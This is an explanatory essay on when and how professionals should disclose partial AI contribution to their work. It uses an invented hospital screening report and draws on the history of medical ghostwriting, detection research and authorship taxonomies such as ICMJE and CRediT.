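# When and how to disclose partial AI contribution to professional work

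## What partial AI contribution is and what disclosure is for

Professionals in many fields now do part of their work with AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model for ideas, drafts, summaries, corrections or criticism, and sign the result. Partial AI contribution is whatever a model produced or shaped in a work that a person otherwise made or directed. Disclosure means telling a reader, client, editor or court that AI contributed, and how. The signatory is the person who answers for the work, such as an author, lawyer, expert or doctor. The same signature can cover a comma the model corrected or a conclusion it supplied, so people who rely on signed work have reason to ask which contributions they should be told about.

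Take an invented case, the hospital report. An analyst signs a report on whether a hospital should adopt a screening test. The test gives each patient a score, and patients who score above a cut-off go on to further examination. If the cut-off is too high, the hospital misses people who are ill. If it is too low, healthy people undergo procedures they do not need. In preparing the report, the analyst used a model for six things. The model:

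- (a) listed the options open to the hospital;
- (b) summarised 40 studies of the test;
- (c) drafted two sections;
- (d) corrected the grammar;
- (e) criticised the draft;
- (f) proposed the cut-off score that became the recommendation.

Suppose the last page carries the line "AI was used in preparing this report". The line is true but nearly useless. Some readers will assume it refers to a spelling checker and read on as before, while others will distrust the whole document, including the pages the analyst wrote alone. None of them will learn that the number the hospital is about to act on came from a model. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about blanket statements in journal articles, which identify neither the passages affected nor the person who used the tool.

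"AI was not used" is false here, though an analyst who thinks of the model as a tidying tool might write it in good faith. Saying nothing about AI is no safer. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that silence in a research article may currently mean: the authors used no AI, they used it in ways they thought minor, they used it substantively and did not disclose it, or they never considered the question. "We used AI only for polishing" is also less clear than it seems. The classification scheme in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) does not count that "only" as a statement of non-use, though it does count an explicit negative, such as a statement that AI played no part in the data analysis.

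### What the model does, and what the text shows

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains that almost any language task can take this form, with the user supplying a prompt and the model continuing from it. The same process answers "list the options", "summarise this study" and "correct the grammar", so a reader can't tell from the tool's name what it was used for.

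Asking a model for light help does not guarantee that it will make only light changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models shifted the meaning of student essays even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and a model rewrote this as the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits. The models tested were small and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the effect may be weaker today, but an analyst who accepts grammar corrections unread still risks a change in meaning.

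The hospital could not fully work out the six uses from the finished report. A sentence recommending a cut-off reads the same whether the analyst calculated the number, took it from a model, or took it from a model and then confirmed it by calculation. Schnell (2026) states the problem formally in *Who Wrote This?*. Let Z be the complete history of a document and X its final words. A label such as "AI-written" is a rule applied to Z, so anyone who has only X must guess the label. With two equally likely sources, even the best possible detector errs at a rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation between the sources, is 0 when both would produce every text equally often and 1 when no text could come from both. For a single sentence containing a number, the overlap between calculating it and taking it from a model must be very large. The choice of rule is also unsettled, because researchers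 have no agreed definition of the text they are trying to detect, as Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*.

A whole document does carry traces of AI contribution, and the best current models detect them well. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94% accuracy on prose and 97% on ideas.

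The most important case for the cut-off is an AI idea in human words, but there is little evidence on it. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 short stories that people wrote from the outlines of AI-generated stories. Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI's in 98% of them, and another leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, did so in 30%. A story with a borrowed plot is also very different from a technical report with one borrowed number, and the models estimate AI's share of the whole document.

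Telling human from machine contributions is harder sentence by sentence. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) had models expand human reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers into full reviews. By their labelling, between 69% and 86% of the resulting sentences mixed human and machine insight, and a few per cent contained only machine insight. Classifiers trained to tell these apart scored about 90% on the raw text and about 60% after the researchers removed stylistic cues. To learn how a particular recommendation came about, the hospital still depends on what the analyst recorded and is willing to tell.

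### Four purposes

How much the analyst should disclose depends on the purpose of disclosure, and people disagree about that. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, who are drafting a common standard for research articles, report a lively debate among the researchers they consulted over whether disclosure should serve accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all of these. It helps to distinguish four purposes: giving credit fairly, letting readers judge reliability, making the work reproducible, and showing who is accountable. In the hospital report, these purposes call for disclosing different uses of AI.

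| Use of the model | Credit | Reliability | Reproducibility | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Listed options | If the winning option was the model's | If the list left one out | Rarely | Who chose among them |
| (b) Summarised 40 studies | A little | Yes | Yes | Who checked the summaries |
| (c) Drafted two sections | Yes | Where the draft added claims | No | Who approved the text |
| (d) Corrected grammar | No | Only if the meaning moved | No | Who reread it |
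| (e) Criticised the draft | If it changed the argument | If the analyst cut or altered a claim | Rarely | Who accepted or rejected each point |
| (f) Proposed the cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Who tested the number |

A model gains nothing from being thanked, so the question of credit is about the analyst. A signature suggests that the signatory did the thinking, and employers and clients reward people on that basis. Medical journals faced a similar problem with human ghostwriters. Grammar correction doesn't raise this concern, because analysts aren't rewarded for their punctuation. Hosseini and colleagues compare such help to the word processor, which is indispensable but never acknowledged.

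Schnell's essay gives a fuller account. He reports that a model connected his question to statistical decision theory, the basis for the essay's mathematics, and that he chose the problem, checked the literature, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. He still declines to call the model a coauthor. He argues that contribution and authorship are different roles, since a computer algebra program can carry out a calculation on which a whole paper depends without being an author.

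A hospital deciding whether to buy the test cares far more about where the report might be wrong than about who deserves praise for it. One misread study could skew the evidence, and a poor cut-off harms patients directly. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, ask authors who pool the results of many studies to report any AI use that "makes or suggests judgements". That plainly includes the cut-off, and it includes the summaries when the model selects which findings to mention.

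The model's criticism of the draft is a harder case because it can affect the report without leaving any of the model's words in it. If the analyst deleted a sound warning because of that criticism, readers lose the warning and have no passage to be suspicious of. Disclosure can also help years later, as the World Conference on Research Integrity's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025) notes. When someone discovers a fault in a particular model, readers can work out which conclusions it affects. They can do this only if the analyst named the model.

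Reproducing the work requires even more detail. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) recommends documenting the tools, the prompts and the steps taken to validate the output. It is worth keeping the original answers too, because the software draws each word from a set of probabilities and the same prompt may produce a different summary next time. This detail matters little for the drafted sections, since nobody needs to regenerate a paragraph to test a recommendation. It may also stop mattering for the cut-off if the analyst recalculates the number from patient data and publishes the calculation, because another analyst could then repeat it without using the model. The number's origin would still be relevant to credit.

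Accountability is the exception, because analysts answer for the whole report however they used AI. NICE, which assesses treatments and tests for the health service in England, takes the same position on economic models built with generative AI. Under its *GenAI best practice principles* (2025), the organisation that submits the evidence remains fully accountable for it.

Some people see no reason to disclose anything further. Jones (2026), in *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*, links to her report from a research integrity conference, and a comment there quotes Adya Misra's view that people need to know only that AI was used and that the authors take responsibility: "The rest seems like a waste of time." That is a fair position if the aim is to know whom to blame, but it doesn't help the hospital decide whether to trust the cut-off today.

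A general acceptance of responsibility also does little for accountability, because it commits the signatory to nothing in particular. Weaver and colleagues compare the generic formula "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content" with statements that a named author reran every analysis and validated the results against the raw data. The specific statements are worth having because they can turn out to be false. If the analyst writes that she compared all 40 summaries with the original papers, the hospital can hold her to that specific claim.

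### Who needs to know

The hospital, as the client, cares whether the advice is sound. It also cares whether its confidential records went to an outside company, however much of the text a model wrote. An ordinary reader, such as a doctor who finds the report two years later, cannot ring the analyst, so she needs the information in the report, preferably beside the recommendation. If the analyst turns the report into a journal article, an editor will want to check it against the journal's rules and find reviewers who can test the AI-assisted parts. If a patient with a missed diagnosis sues, a court will want to know who formed the opinion about the cut-off and whether that person can defend it under questioning. A regulator, or a body like NICE that evaluates the test, may want to rerun the analysis, which requires prompts and outputs that would clutter the client's copy.

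So the analyst may owe one audience a sentence and another an appendix. She decides what to disclose, but she is not the best judge of what they need. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) found that, in hypothetical cases, people in the reader's position thought disclosure necessary more often than people in the writer's. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers wanted disclosure more, while writers felt less need for it. The cases concerned things like job applications, tutorials and stories, and a professional with a client may feel a stronger duty to disclose.

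### Permission, citation and marking

Disclosure does not settle whether the analyst may use a model at all. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* restricts AI methods to cases where they have demonstrable value, and that condition applies whatever the author later reports. The law sets other conditions, on data protection and copyright for instance. If the analyst pasted patient records into a public chatbot without authority, disclosing it would not make it lawful. Even a hospital that encourages its analysts to use AI may still want to hear about the cut-off.

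A citation points the reader to a source she can consult. The 40 studies need citations no matter who summarised them, and a footnote to a chatbot cannot replace those citations because the reader cannot look up the evidence behind its answer. Hosseini and colleagues warn that text a model generates from scratch can obscure which earlier authors the ideas came from. The analyst may therefore need to disclose that a model proposed the cut-off and also cite whatever study supports it.

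Software handles machine-readable marking. A watermark is a detectable signal that a developer builds into a model's output. A signed provenance record travels with a document and logs how someone produced it. Its cryptographic signature guards against tampering, though Schnell cautions that a valid signature does not prove the recorded history true or complete. A watermark might survive in the two drafted sections of the hospital report, but it would miss the cut-off, which the analyst typed in herself. Disclosures can also be machine-readable, as the World Conference on Research Integrity paper recommends, but a disclosure is still a statement by a person who can answer questions about it.

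### The questions that follow

The analyst still has to decide which of her AI uses cross the disclosure threshold, the rule that separates uses she must disclose from those she need not. Most proposals require disclosure if the AI's contribution was substantive, meaning that it affected the meaning, evidence, reasoning or conclusions of the work, but they use different tests to decide this. The cut-off would count as substantive under nearly any test, while the list of options and the criticism of the draft might or might not, depending on the test.

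She then has to choose a form of disclosure, which might be a sentence at the end, a list of tasks, a note beside each affected claim, or a verification statement of which outputs someone checked and how. If she had used the model only for grammar, it might be a null declaration, an explicit statement that no AI use crossed the threshold.

Disclosure might leave her responsibility as signatory unchanged, or it might add a duty to show that she checked the model's work. It might also reduce the hospital's trust in her, which gives her a reason to disclose less.

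## Ghostwriting in medical journals and how far the comparison with AI holds

Medical journals had trouble with hidden contributors long before chatbots. Drug companies hired writers to prepare articles, and professors signed them. Readers saw a respectable name and could not tell who had done the work. The comparison with AI holds only in part, because ghostwriting combined several wrongs and AI use involves only some of them.

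A ghost author contributed enough to be listed as an author but is not, while a guest author is listed after contributing too little. The two often occur together, because a company that has written an article needs someone to name as its author. An acknowledged medical writer is neither, even if she drafted every paragraph, because readers can see that she did and, if the acknowledgement is a good one, who paid her.

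### How a company made an article

The fullest account of the process comes from litigation against the drug company Wyeth. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancers that developed while they were taking Prempro, Wyeth's hormone treatment for menopause. About 1,500 internal documents became public after the journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the case. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses them to reconstruct how Wyeth got its articles written. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, so she was not a neutral party, but she quotes the documents at length.

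Wyeth worked mostly with DesignWrite, a medical communications company. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings on publication strategy, and the publication plans set out the messages doctors were to take away. DesignWrite wrote a first draft, then worked Wyeth's comments into a second. Only this company-approved draft went to the academic who was to sign the article. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped submit to a journal. DesignWrite's writers also answered the journal's reviewers. When one reviewer wanted to change a statement that no definitive causal link existed between oestrogen therapy and breast cancer, the writers replied that the request was unjustified.

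DesignWrite charged $20,000, and later $25,000, for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing, though they did get a publication. The documents use "writer" for the person who wrote the article and "author" for the person whose name appeared on it.

The planned messages appeared in print. Notes from a meeting in 2000 list John Eden as the suggested author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in Prempro, cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's assignment form called for reasons why they might not. Eden's article, published in 2003, described the epidemiological results as inconsistent and the laboratory evidence against progestin as lacking.

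Wyeth's interests could also change what an author appeared to think. In 1999 a ghostwritten article signed by Curtis warned that the risks and benefits of SERMs, a competing class of drugs, needed better evaluation. But Wyeth was developing its own SERM, and the planners decided to suggest that future SERMs might be better. Curtis's 2001 article described future generations of these drugs as "eagerly anticipated". To a reader of both articles, Curtis would have seemed to have become more optimistic about SERMs.

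Some academics resisted. Sandra Leiblum, invited to co-author a review of hormones and sexuality, wrote back that she seemed to be "more of an 'editor'" than the main writer. Her contact at DesignWrite had explained the arrangement by saying "we become your postdocs!" Leiblum then found factual errors in the material and too much emphasis on hormones, and she agreed to sign only after DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. Another author tried unsuccessfully to have the ghostwriter credited as a coauthor. Fugh-Berman interprets the company's approach as generally allowing revisions as long as they did not change the marketing message.

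In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, showed that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease. Fugh-Berman concludes that marketing messages in journals "almost certainly" contributed to millions of women using hormone therapy without a medical need for it. That is plausible, but the documents are evidence of what Wyeth wanted doctors to believe, not of how many prescriptions the articles produced.

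Other companies also used ghostwriters. Fugh-Berman lists several other drugs with documented ghostwriting, including Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). Court documents from the rofecoxib litigation, most dating from 1996 to 2004, showed that Merck employees prepared clinical trial reports before the company recruited outside academics as authors.

### Hidden authors and wrong conclusions

Two long-running disputes show that whether a paper was ghostwritten and whether it is wrong are separate questions, even when the paper comes from a drug company.

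Study 329 was a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers. The 2001 report concluded that the drug was safe and effective for them. In 2012 its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wide set of charges, including an allegation that the report was misleading and that the company had helped prepare and distribute it. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that critics also allege that the paper was ghostwritten, which its authors deny, and that at least 10 of the 22 authors made no substantial contribution, which would make them guest authors.

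*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the data from a trial that had randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. On a standard depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.20). Suicidal thoughts and behaviour increased in the paroxetine group. Reaching these findings required access to the trial data, but did not require finding out who wrote the original paper.

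The journal has still not retracted the paper. It attached an expression of concern in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, and a judge later dismissed the suit, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports.

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, posed no health risk to humans. Documents released in a 2017 lawsuit included an email in which an employee of Monsanto, which made Roundup, proposed saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing" while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. The journal retracted the review in November 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years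 after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), the editor, Martin van den Berg, was mainly concerned that the review appeared to have hidden co-writers. He also objected that it had relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed.

In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (July 2026), the toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called for the journal to reverse his decision. They argue that nobody has shown a scientific flaw in the review, that it disclosed the limits on the authors' access to data, and that regulators with fuller data later reached similar conclusions. They also say earlier investigations found the ghostwriting claims lacking. Several signatories work or have worked for chemical companies or consultancies, and one edited the journal from 2002 to 2009.

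They have a point about the evidence. One email doesn't establish who wrote which paragraph, and that is hard to find out now because Kroes and Munro are dead and Williams did not reply to the editor. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, found no evidence that he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. But "no scientific flaw" is a weaker defence of a review than of an experiment, because people read a review largely for the judgement of whoever signed it. If the manufacturer supplied that judgement, readers did not get the judgement they expected, even if it was correct. The hospital could make the same complaint about a cut-off that turns out to be sound.

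News of ghostwriting doesn't always reach the people who need it, either. Scholars who traced the 2000 review found that research papers, policy documents and Wikipedia articles kept citing it uncritically after 2017. *Mother Jones* obtained a memo showing that the US Environmental Protection Agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten another influential glyphosate paper, from 2013. The agency kept relying on that paper and never informed the public, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026).

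### How common it was

The most quoted figure for ghost authorship, 75%, comes from *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* by Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007). They studied 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995, comparing each trial's protocol, the plan written beforehand, with the paper that reported it. They counted a ghost author if someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript was not named as an author or in the acknowledgements. That was true of 33 trials. Because the sample was small, the real rate for such trials could be anywhere from about 60% to 87%.

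Other studies have produced much lower numbers.

| What researchers examined | How they looked for ghosts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 44 company-initiated trials, approved 1994–95 | Compared protocols with papers | Ghost authors in 75% |
| 809 articles in six medical journals, 1996 | Surveyed the authors in confidence | Ghost authors in 11% or 13% |
| Articles about the antidepressant Zoloft | Used a communications company's internal list | Such companies managed 18–40% |
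| 1,878 papers by social scientists | Asked who had done which task | Ghost authors in 3.4% |

The two figures for the 1996 survey come from different later papers. Gøtzsche and colleagues give 13%, while *Transgression in scientific communication* gives 11% with ghost authors, 19% with guest authors and 2% with both. The difference may come from how people count the overlap.

Much of the gap between 75% and the other estimates exists because the others relied on asking people instead of checking documents. Authors have little reason to admit to ghostwriting, and Sismondo (2007) points out in *Ghost Management* that a guest author may see too little of how an article was produced to realise that a company managed it. He prefers the term "ghost management" because a company can steer a paper without writing it, which a survey about writing will miss.

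The result also depends on how ghost authorship is defined. In 31 of the trials, the ghosts that Gøtzsche and colleagues identified were statisticians, and many authors might not think a company statistician should be listed on the paper. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, notes that the study's test is only loosely based on the usual authorship criteria, which require a contribution to both the research and the writing. This caution is reasonable, but it would matter more if the papers had at least thanked these people. When Gøtzsche and colleagues also counted people whom a paper thanked but did not list as authors, the share of trials with ghost authors rose to 91%.

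The study had very little evidence about hired writers, because the protocols never mentioned them and four of the 44 papers acknowledged one. The best-known statistic on ghostwriting therefore mostly counts uncredited statisticians.

Finally, the samples differ. Company trials, unlike most social science, have marketing departments behind them. *And the credit goes to …*, the source of the social science figure, found at least one guest author on about 43% of papers, so undeserved author credits are far more common in that field than missing ones. Nearly all the medical figures are also old. *A portrait of commissioned literature*, a 2026 study, still has to draw on trials approved in the mid-1990s, and it argues that the industry's secrecy makes a firm number difficult or impossible to produce.

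### Naming the writer

Editors and companies mostly chose to disclose hired writers' work rather than ban it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, treats help with writing as grounds for an acknowledgement, not for authorship. Good Publication Practice, a guideline for company-sponsored research first published in 2003 and last revised in 2022, recommends disclosing professional writing help and its funding. A proper acknowledgement therefore gives the writer's name, what they did and who paid.

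There isn't much evidence that this worked. The trials that Gøtzsche and colleagues studied mostly predate the 2003 guideline, so they can't show whether it had an effect. Early support was patchy. By 2007, six drug companies had endorsed the guideline and 18 contractors had agreed to recommend it to clients. *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, had the subtitle "New Perspectives but Few Solutions in Sight". The situation may well have improved since then, but counting acknowledgements would not settle the question, because an increase could mean more honesty or simply more hired writers.

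An accurate acknowledgement can also leave out what matters. In 2001 Wyeth paid for a journal supplement on hormone therapy and breast health, which went to 128,000 physicians. The supplement disclosed an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and stated that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had prepared the drafts at $25,000 an article. Readers knew that Wyeth had paid, but probably assumed it was funding independent experts.

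The glyphosate review also had an acknowledgement, which thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and for discussions. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that this was appropriate. If the email is accurate, those scientists wrote the paper, and the acknowledgement described their role very incompletely. The line "AI was used in preparing this report" is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out what the AI contributed.

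The reanalysis of Study 329 is a better model. Le Noury and colleagues state who obtained the data, who analysed the drug's benefits and who analysed its harms. They also disclose that one of them had been an expert witness against GlaxoSmithKline and that a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents. A sceptical reader knows which way the team might lean and who did the part she doubts, and she can download the data tables and redo that part.

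In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, Gøtzsche argues that journals and universities should go further and treat ghostwriting as scientific misconduct. His case is strongest where the people who would have to disclose it gain by keeping quiet. An analyst who expects to lose the hospital's trust by admitting to AI use has a similar but weaker incentive to stay quiet.

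### Is there a hidden interest?

The main reason to object to DesignWrite's articles is that Wyeth was selling the drug. If doctors had known about Wyeth's role, they could have given less weight to the articles' reassurance about breast cancer. Such interests may affect even work that people write themselves. In *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2011), Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues found signs of a connection between authors' industry funding and the tone of their opinion pieces.

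A model has no stake in the hospital's decision or in the company that makes the screening test, and nobody gave it a list of messages to include. If ghostwriting was wrong because it hid an interest, an analyst who gets a model's help with two sections of her report has done nothing comparable. This objection to the comparison seems right to me for most ordinary use.

The difference between AI drafting and ghostwriting is smaller when someone with a stake is using the model. Suppose a manufacturer had a model write a report on its test for a hospital, and an analyst merely signed it. That would be traditional ghostwriting, with the model replacing DesignWrite at a tiny fraction of $25,000 a review. A note that AI drafted the text would be true, but it would omit the manufacturer's involvement, which is what the hospital needs to know about.

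The model's developer is also a company, but it has no obvious stake in a cut-off score for a screening test. It would have one if the report compared AI diagnostic products and the developer sold one of them. The model's name would then be as relevant as a sponsor's name.

Training can also slant a model's answers without anyone intending it, because models learn from published text and some of that text is ghostwritten. The 2000 glyphosate review had 614 citations by the time of its retraction and was among the 0.1% most cited papers on the subject. A model trained on the review and on text that repeats it may present Monsanto's account as the general view. The same could happen with hormone therapy. An analyst who asks for a summary of the literature has no easy way to notice this, and the developer may not know either.

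Disclosure helps less with this kind of slant. A doctor who reads that Wyeth paid for an article knows which claims to doubt and in which direction, but a hospital told that a model summarised the studies doesn't know how the summaries are slanted. It can't simply discount them, so someone has to compare them with the studies. The slant may also spread further. Wyeth had to recruit its authors one at a time, whereas analysts at many hospitals may put the same question to the same few models and all get the same slant.

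### Did the signatory earn the credit?

McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, objects that ghostwriting gives the academics who use it an unfair advantage, because publications bring prestige and promotion. He also describes authorship as an assertion of intellectual responsibility, and says that readers expect a review to contain the analysis and conclusions of the people who signed it.

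Gøtzsche and colleagues thought it wrong to deny statisticians the chance to comment on and approve a paper. That part of their complaint does not apply to AI, because a model loses nothing by being denied that chance. The unfair advantage is also smaller if every analyst has access to similar models.

The remaining problem is that the reader is mistaken about what the signatory did, and its seriousness depends on what readers expect. Few people feel cheated when they learn that a minister had a speechwriter. If AI drafting becomes routine, readers may stop assuming that the analyst wrote her own sentences, and the two sections AI drafted will bother them less. They will probably still assume that she worked out the recommendation.

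People also use credit to judge competence. Gøtzsche recalls single-author papers with statistical analyses far beyond the author's ability and no mention of who had done them. Such an author once needed help from a company or a generous colleague, but can now use an AI model. If the hospital hires the analyst for a harder job because it admires the cut-off analysis, it may be relying on a skill she doesn't have, and she may be unable to spot the model's mistakes.

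### Can the signatory vouch for the work?

The comparison with AI is closest on whether named authors can vouch for their work, though the cause is different. In the Copenhagen trials, the companies collected the data, and none of the protocols gave the clinical investigators a role in the analysis. Many investigators, however conscientious, were poorly placed to vouch for the results.

The hospital's analyst can open the 40 studies, compare the summaries with them and recalculate the cut-off, provided she has the time and the skill. She can then vouch for the work in a way that many guest authors could not. If she doesn't check, she is no better placed than they were and has less excuse. Leiblum caught the errors in DesignWrite's material because she knew the subject and read the text critically, and a signatory who uses a model needs to do the same.

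A model's contribution is harder to investigate than a human ghostwriter's. Lawyers in the Wyeth case could question DesignWrite's staff under oath about what they had written and why. A model can't testify, and asking it again why it proposed the cut-off produces a new answer, which may have little to do with how the original proposal came about. The saved conversation is the closest substitute for testimony.

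Those records matter because ghostwriting rarely came to light by itself. Writers, authors and sponsors all had reasons to keep quiet, as Sismondo observes, and many published accounts began with lawsuits or investigative journalism. The Wyeth and Monsanto cases depended on emails and drafts that the companies had kept. An analyst can delete an AI chat in seconds, perhaps without anyone else at the hospital having seen it.

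### Who was in charge?

Wyeth and DesignWrite chose the subject, the message and the journal, and the academic author joined late. The companies treated authors as interchangeable. One Wyeth employee advised colleagues to reuse old commissioned papers by giving new authors the ghostwriter's draft without the first author's changes.

The person who signs AI-assisted work usually starts it. The analyst had the hospital's question before she opened the chatbot, and she decided what to ask and what to keep. "Ghostwriter" poorly describes the model's role in listing options, helping with grammar and criticizing her draft. The term better fits its role in the two sections it drafted, especially if she changed little.

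The missing statisticians are a closer precedent for the cut-off. They may not have written any of the text of the published papers, but their analyses shaped which conclusions the papers could support. A rule that covered only writing would have left them out, and it would also leave out the model that supplied the hospital's number.

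## Authors, contributors and taxonomies of contribution

In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that journals replace the list of authors with a list of contributors and what each had done. A statistician who analysed the data would be listed for that work, even if she had written none of the paper. Most schemes for describing AI's part in research borrow this idea. But Rennie and his colleagues assumed that whoever did the work could also answer for it, which an AI model can't do.

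### Contributors and guarantors

Under the proposal, a contributor was anyone who had added something substantial to the research and took responsibility for that part, whether or not they helped write or revise the paper. A guarantor had also contributed substantially, and had organised and overseen the work and double-checked its integrity. According to *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms*, an interview study with European researchers, the proposal responded to changes in how scientists worked and to a fear that authors' accountability was becoming diluted. It was also meant to share recognition more fairly.

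An honest list of this kind would have shown readers of Wyeth's articles that DesignWrite's employee was the writer and that the professor had commented on a finished draft. A dishonest company could still have left the writer out, but it could no longer have justified this by arguing that she didn't count as an author.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) considered replacing authors with contributors and guarantors, and decided to keep authors. It now strongly encourages journals to publish each person's contribution, but it also sets a test for the byline. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to have done all of the following:

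1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approved the final version;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

People who meet all four criteria should be authors, and the paper should acknowledge those who meet only some. A company could exploit this by never showing its statistician the draft, so that she could not review or approve it. ICMJE therefore wants everyone who made a substantial contribution to the research to have the chance to help write and approve the paper.

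Editors need such a test because a list of contributions does not tell them who deserves to be an author. ICMJE points out that the lists remove much of the ambiguity but leave open how much, and how well, someone must contribute to qualify as an author. *Transparency in authors’ contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (2018) recommended a looser test, under which analysing the data or drafting the paper can be enough by itself. Authors are personally accountable for their own contributions and must also ensure that questions about everyone else's work are answered, which makes each of them a little like Rennie's guarantor.

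### What CRediT records

At first, journals that published contributions did so in their own ways, so readers could not easily compare them. CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, has offered a common vocabulary since 2015. It has 14 roles:

- conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources and data curation;
- writing the original draft, writing in the sense of review and editing, and visualization;
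- supervision, project administration and funding acquisition.

Under CRediT, one person can have several roles and people can share a role. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (2026) emphasises that CRediT does not determine who is an author. A journal can use it alongside the ICMJE criteria or any other authorship criteria.

A CRediT entry contains little about the work itself. "Formal analysis" looks the same for a careful analysis and a botched one. It also looks the same for an afternoon's work and a year's, unless the authors use an optional label to mark someone's part as lead, equal or supporting. *Authorship Matrix* proposed going further by putting numbers on each author's contribution, though it concedes that detailed numbers may start arguments. Two colleagues who agree that they both worked on the analysis may still disagree about whether the split was 60–40.

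CRediT does better on checking, because its "validation" role covers people who verified that the results could be reproduced. But a validation entry doesn't show which results they checked or what they found. If the hospital report had two analysts and listed one under validation, the hospital would not know whether she had recalculated the cut-off or only opened a few of the 40 studies.

The taxonomy also has few roles for people who influence a paper without doing research. *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* (2016) notes that the taxonomy has no role for instigating a study, owning the data or marketing the product. Wyeth's marketing department, which held the meetings where the articles' arguments were decided, would not clearly fit any of the 14 roles.

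### Why a model cannot be an author

The model in the hospital report could reasonably be called an author if contribution were the only criterion. It proposed the cut-off, drafted two sections and criticised the draft. ICMJE's rules would entitle a colleague who had done the same work to see and approve the final version.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) argues that chatbots cannot be authors because authors must be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of their work, and chatbots cannot be. People are responsible for whatever the chatbots produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, takes the same position. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) recounts that editorials in *Science* and *Nature* made similar arguments in 2023.

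Whoever is accountable for the cut-off has to explain it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. A model might explain it decently, perhaps better than the analyst, but it can't bear the consequences. The hospital can refuse to hire the analyst again, and a court may be able to make her pay, whereas the model has no job or money to lose. It also can't make a lasting commitment, because its developer may have withdrawn it by the time a patient complains.

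The hospital would still need the analyst to be accountable for the report, because the AI's developer hasn't read it and couldn't defend its conclusions. The developer might one day promise to compensate hospitals for bad advice, which would be worth having, but that promise would work like a product warranty.

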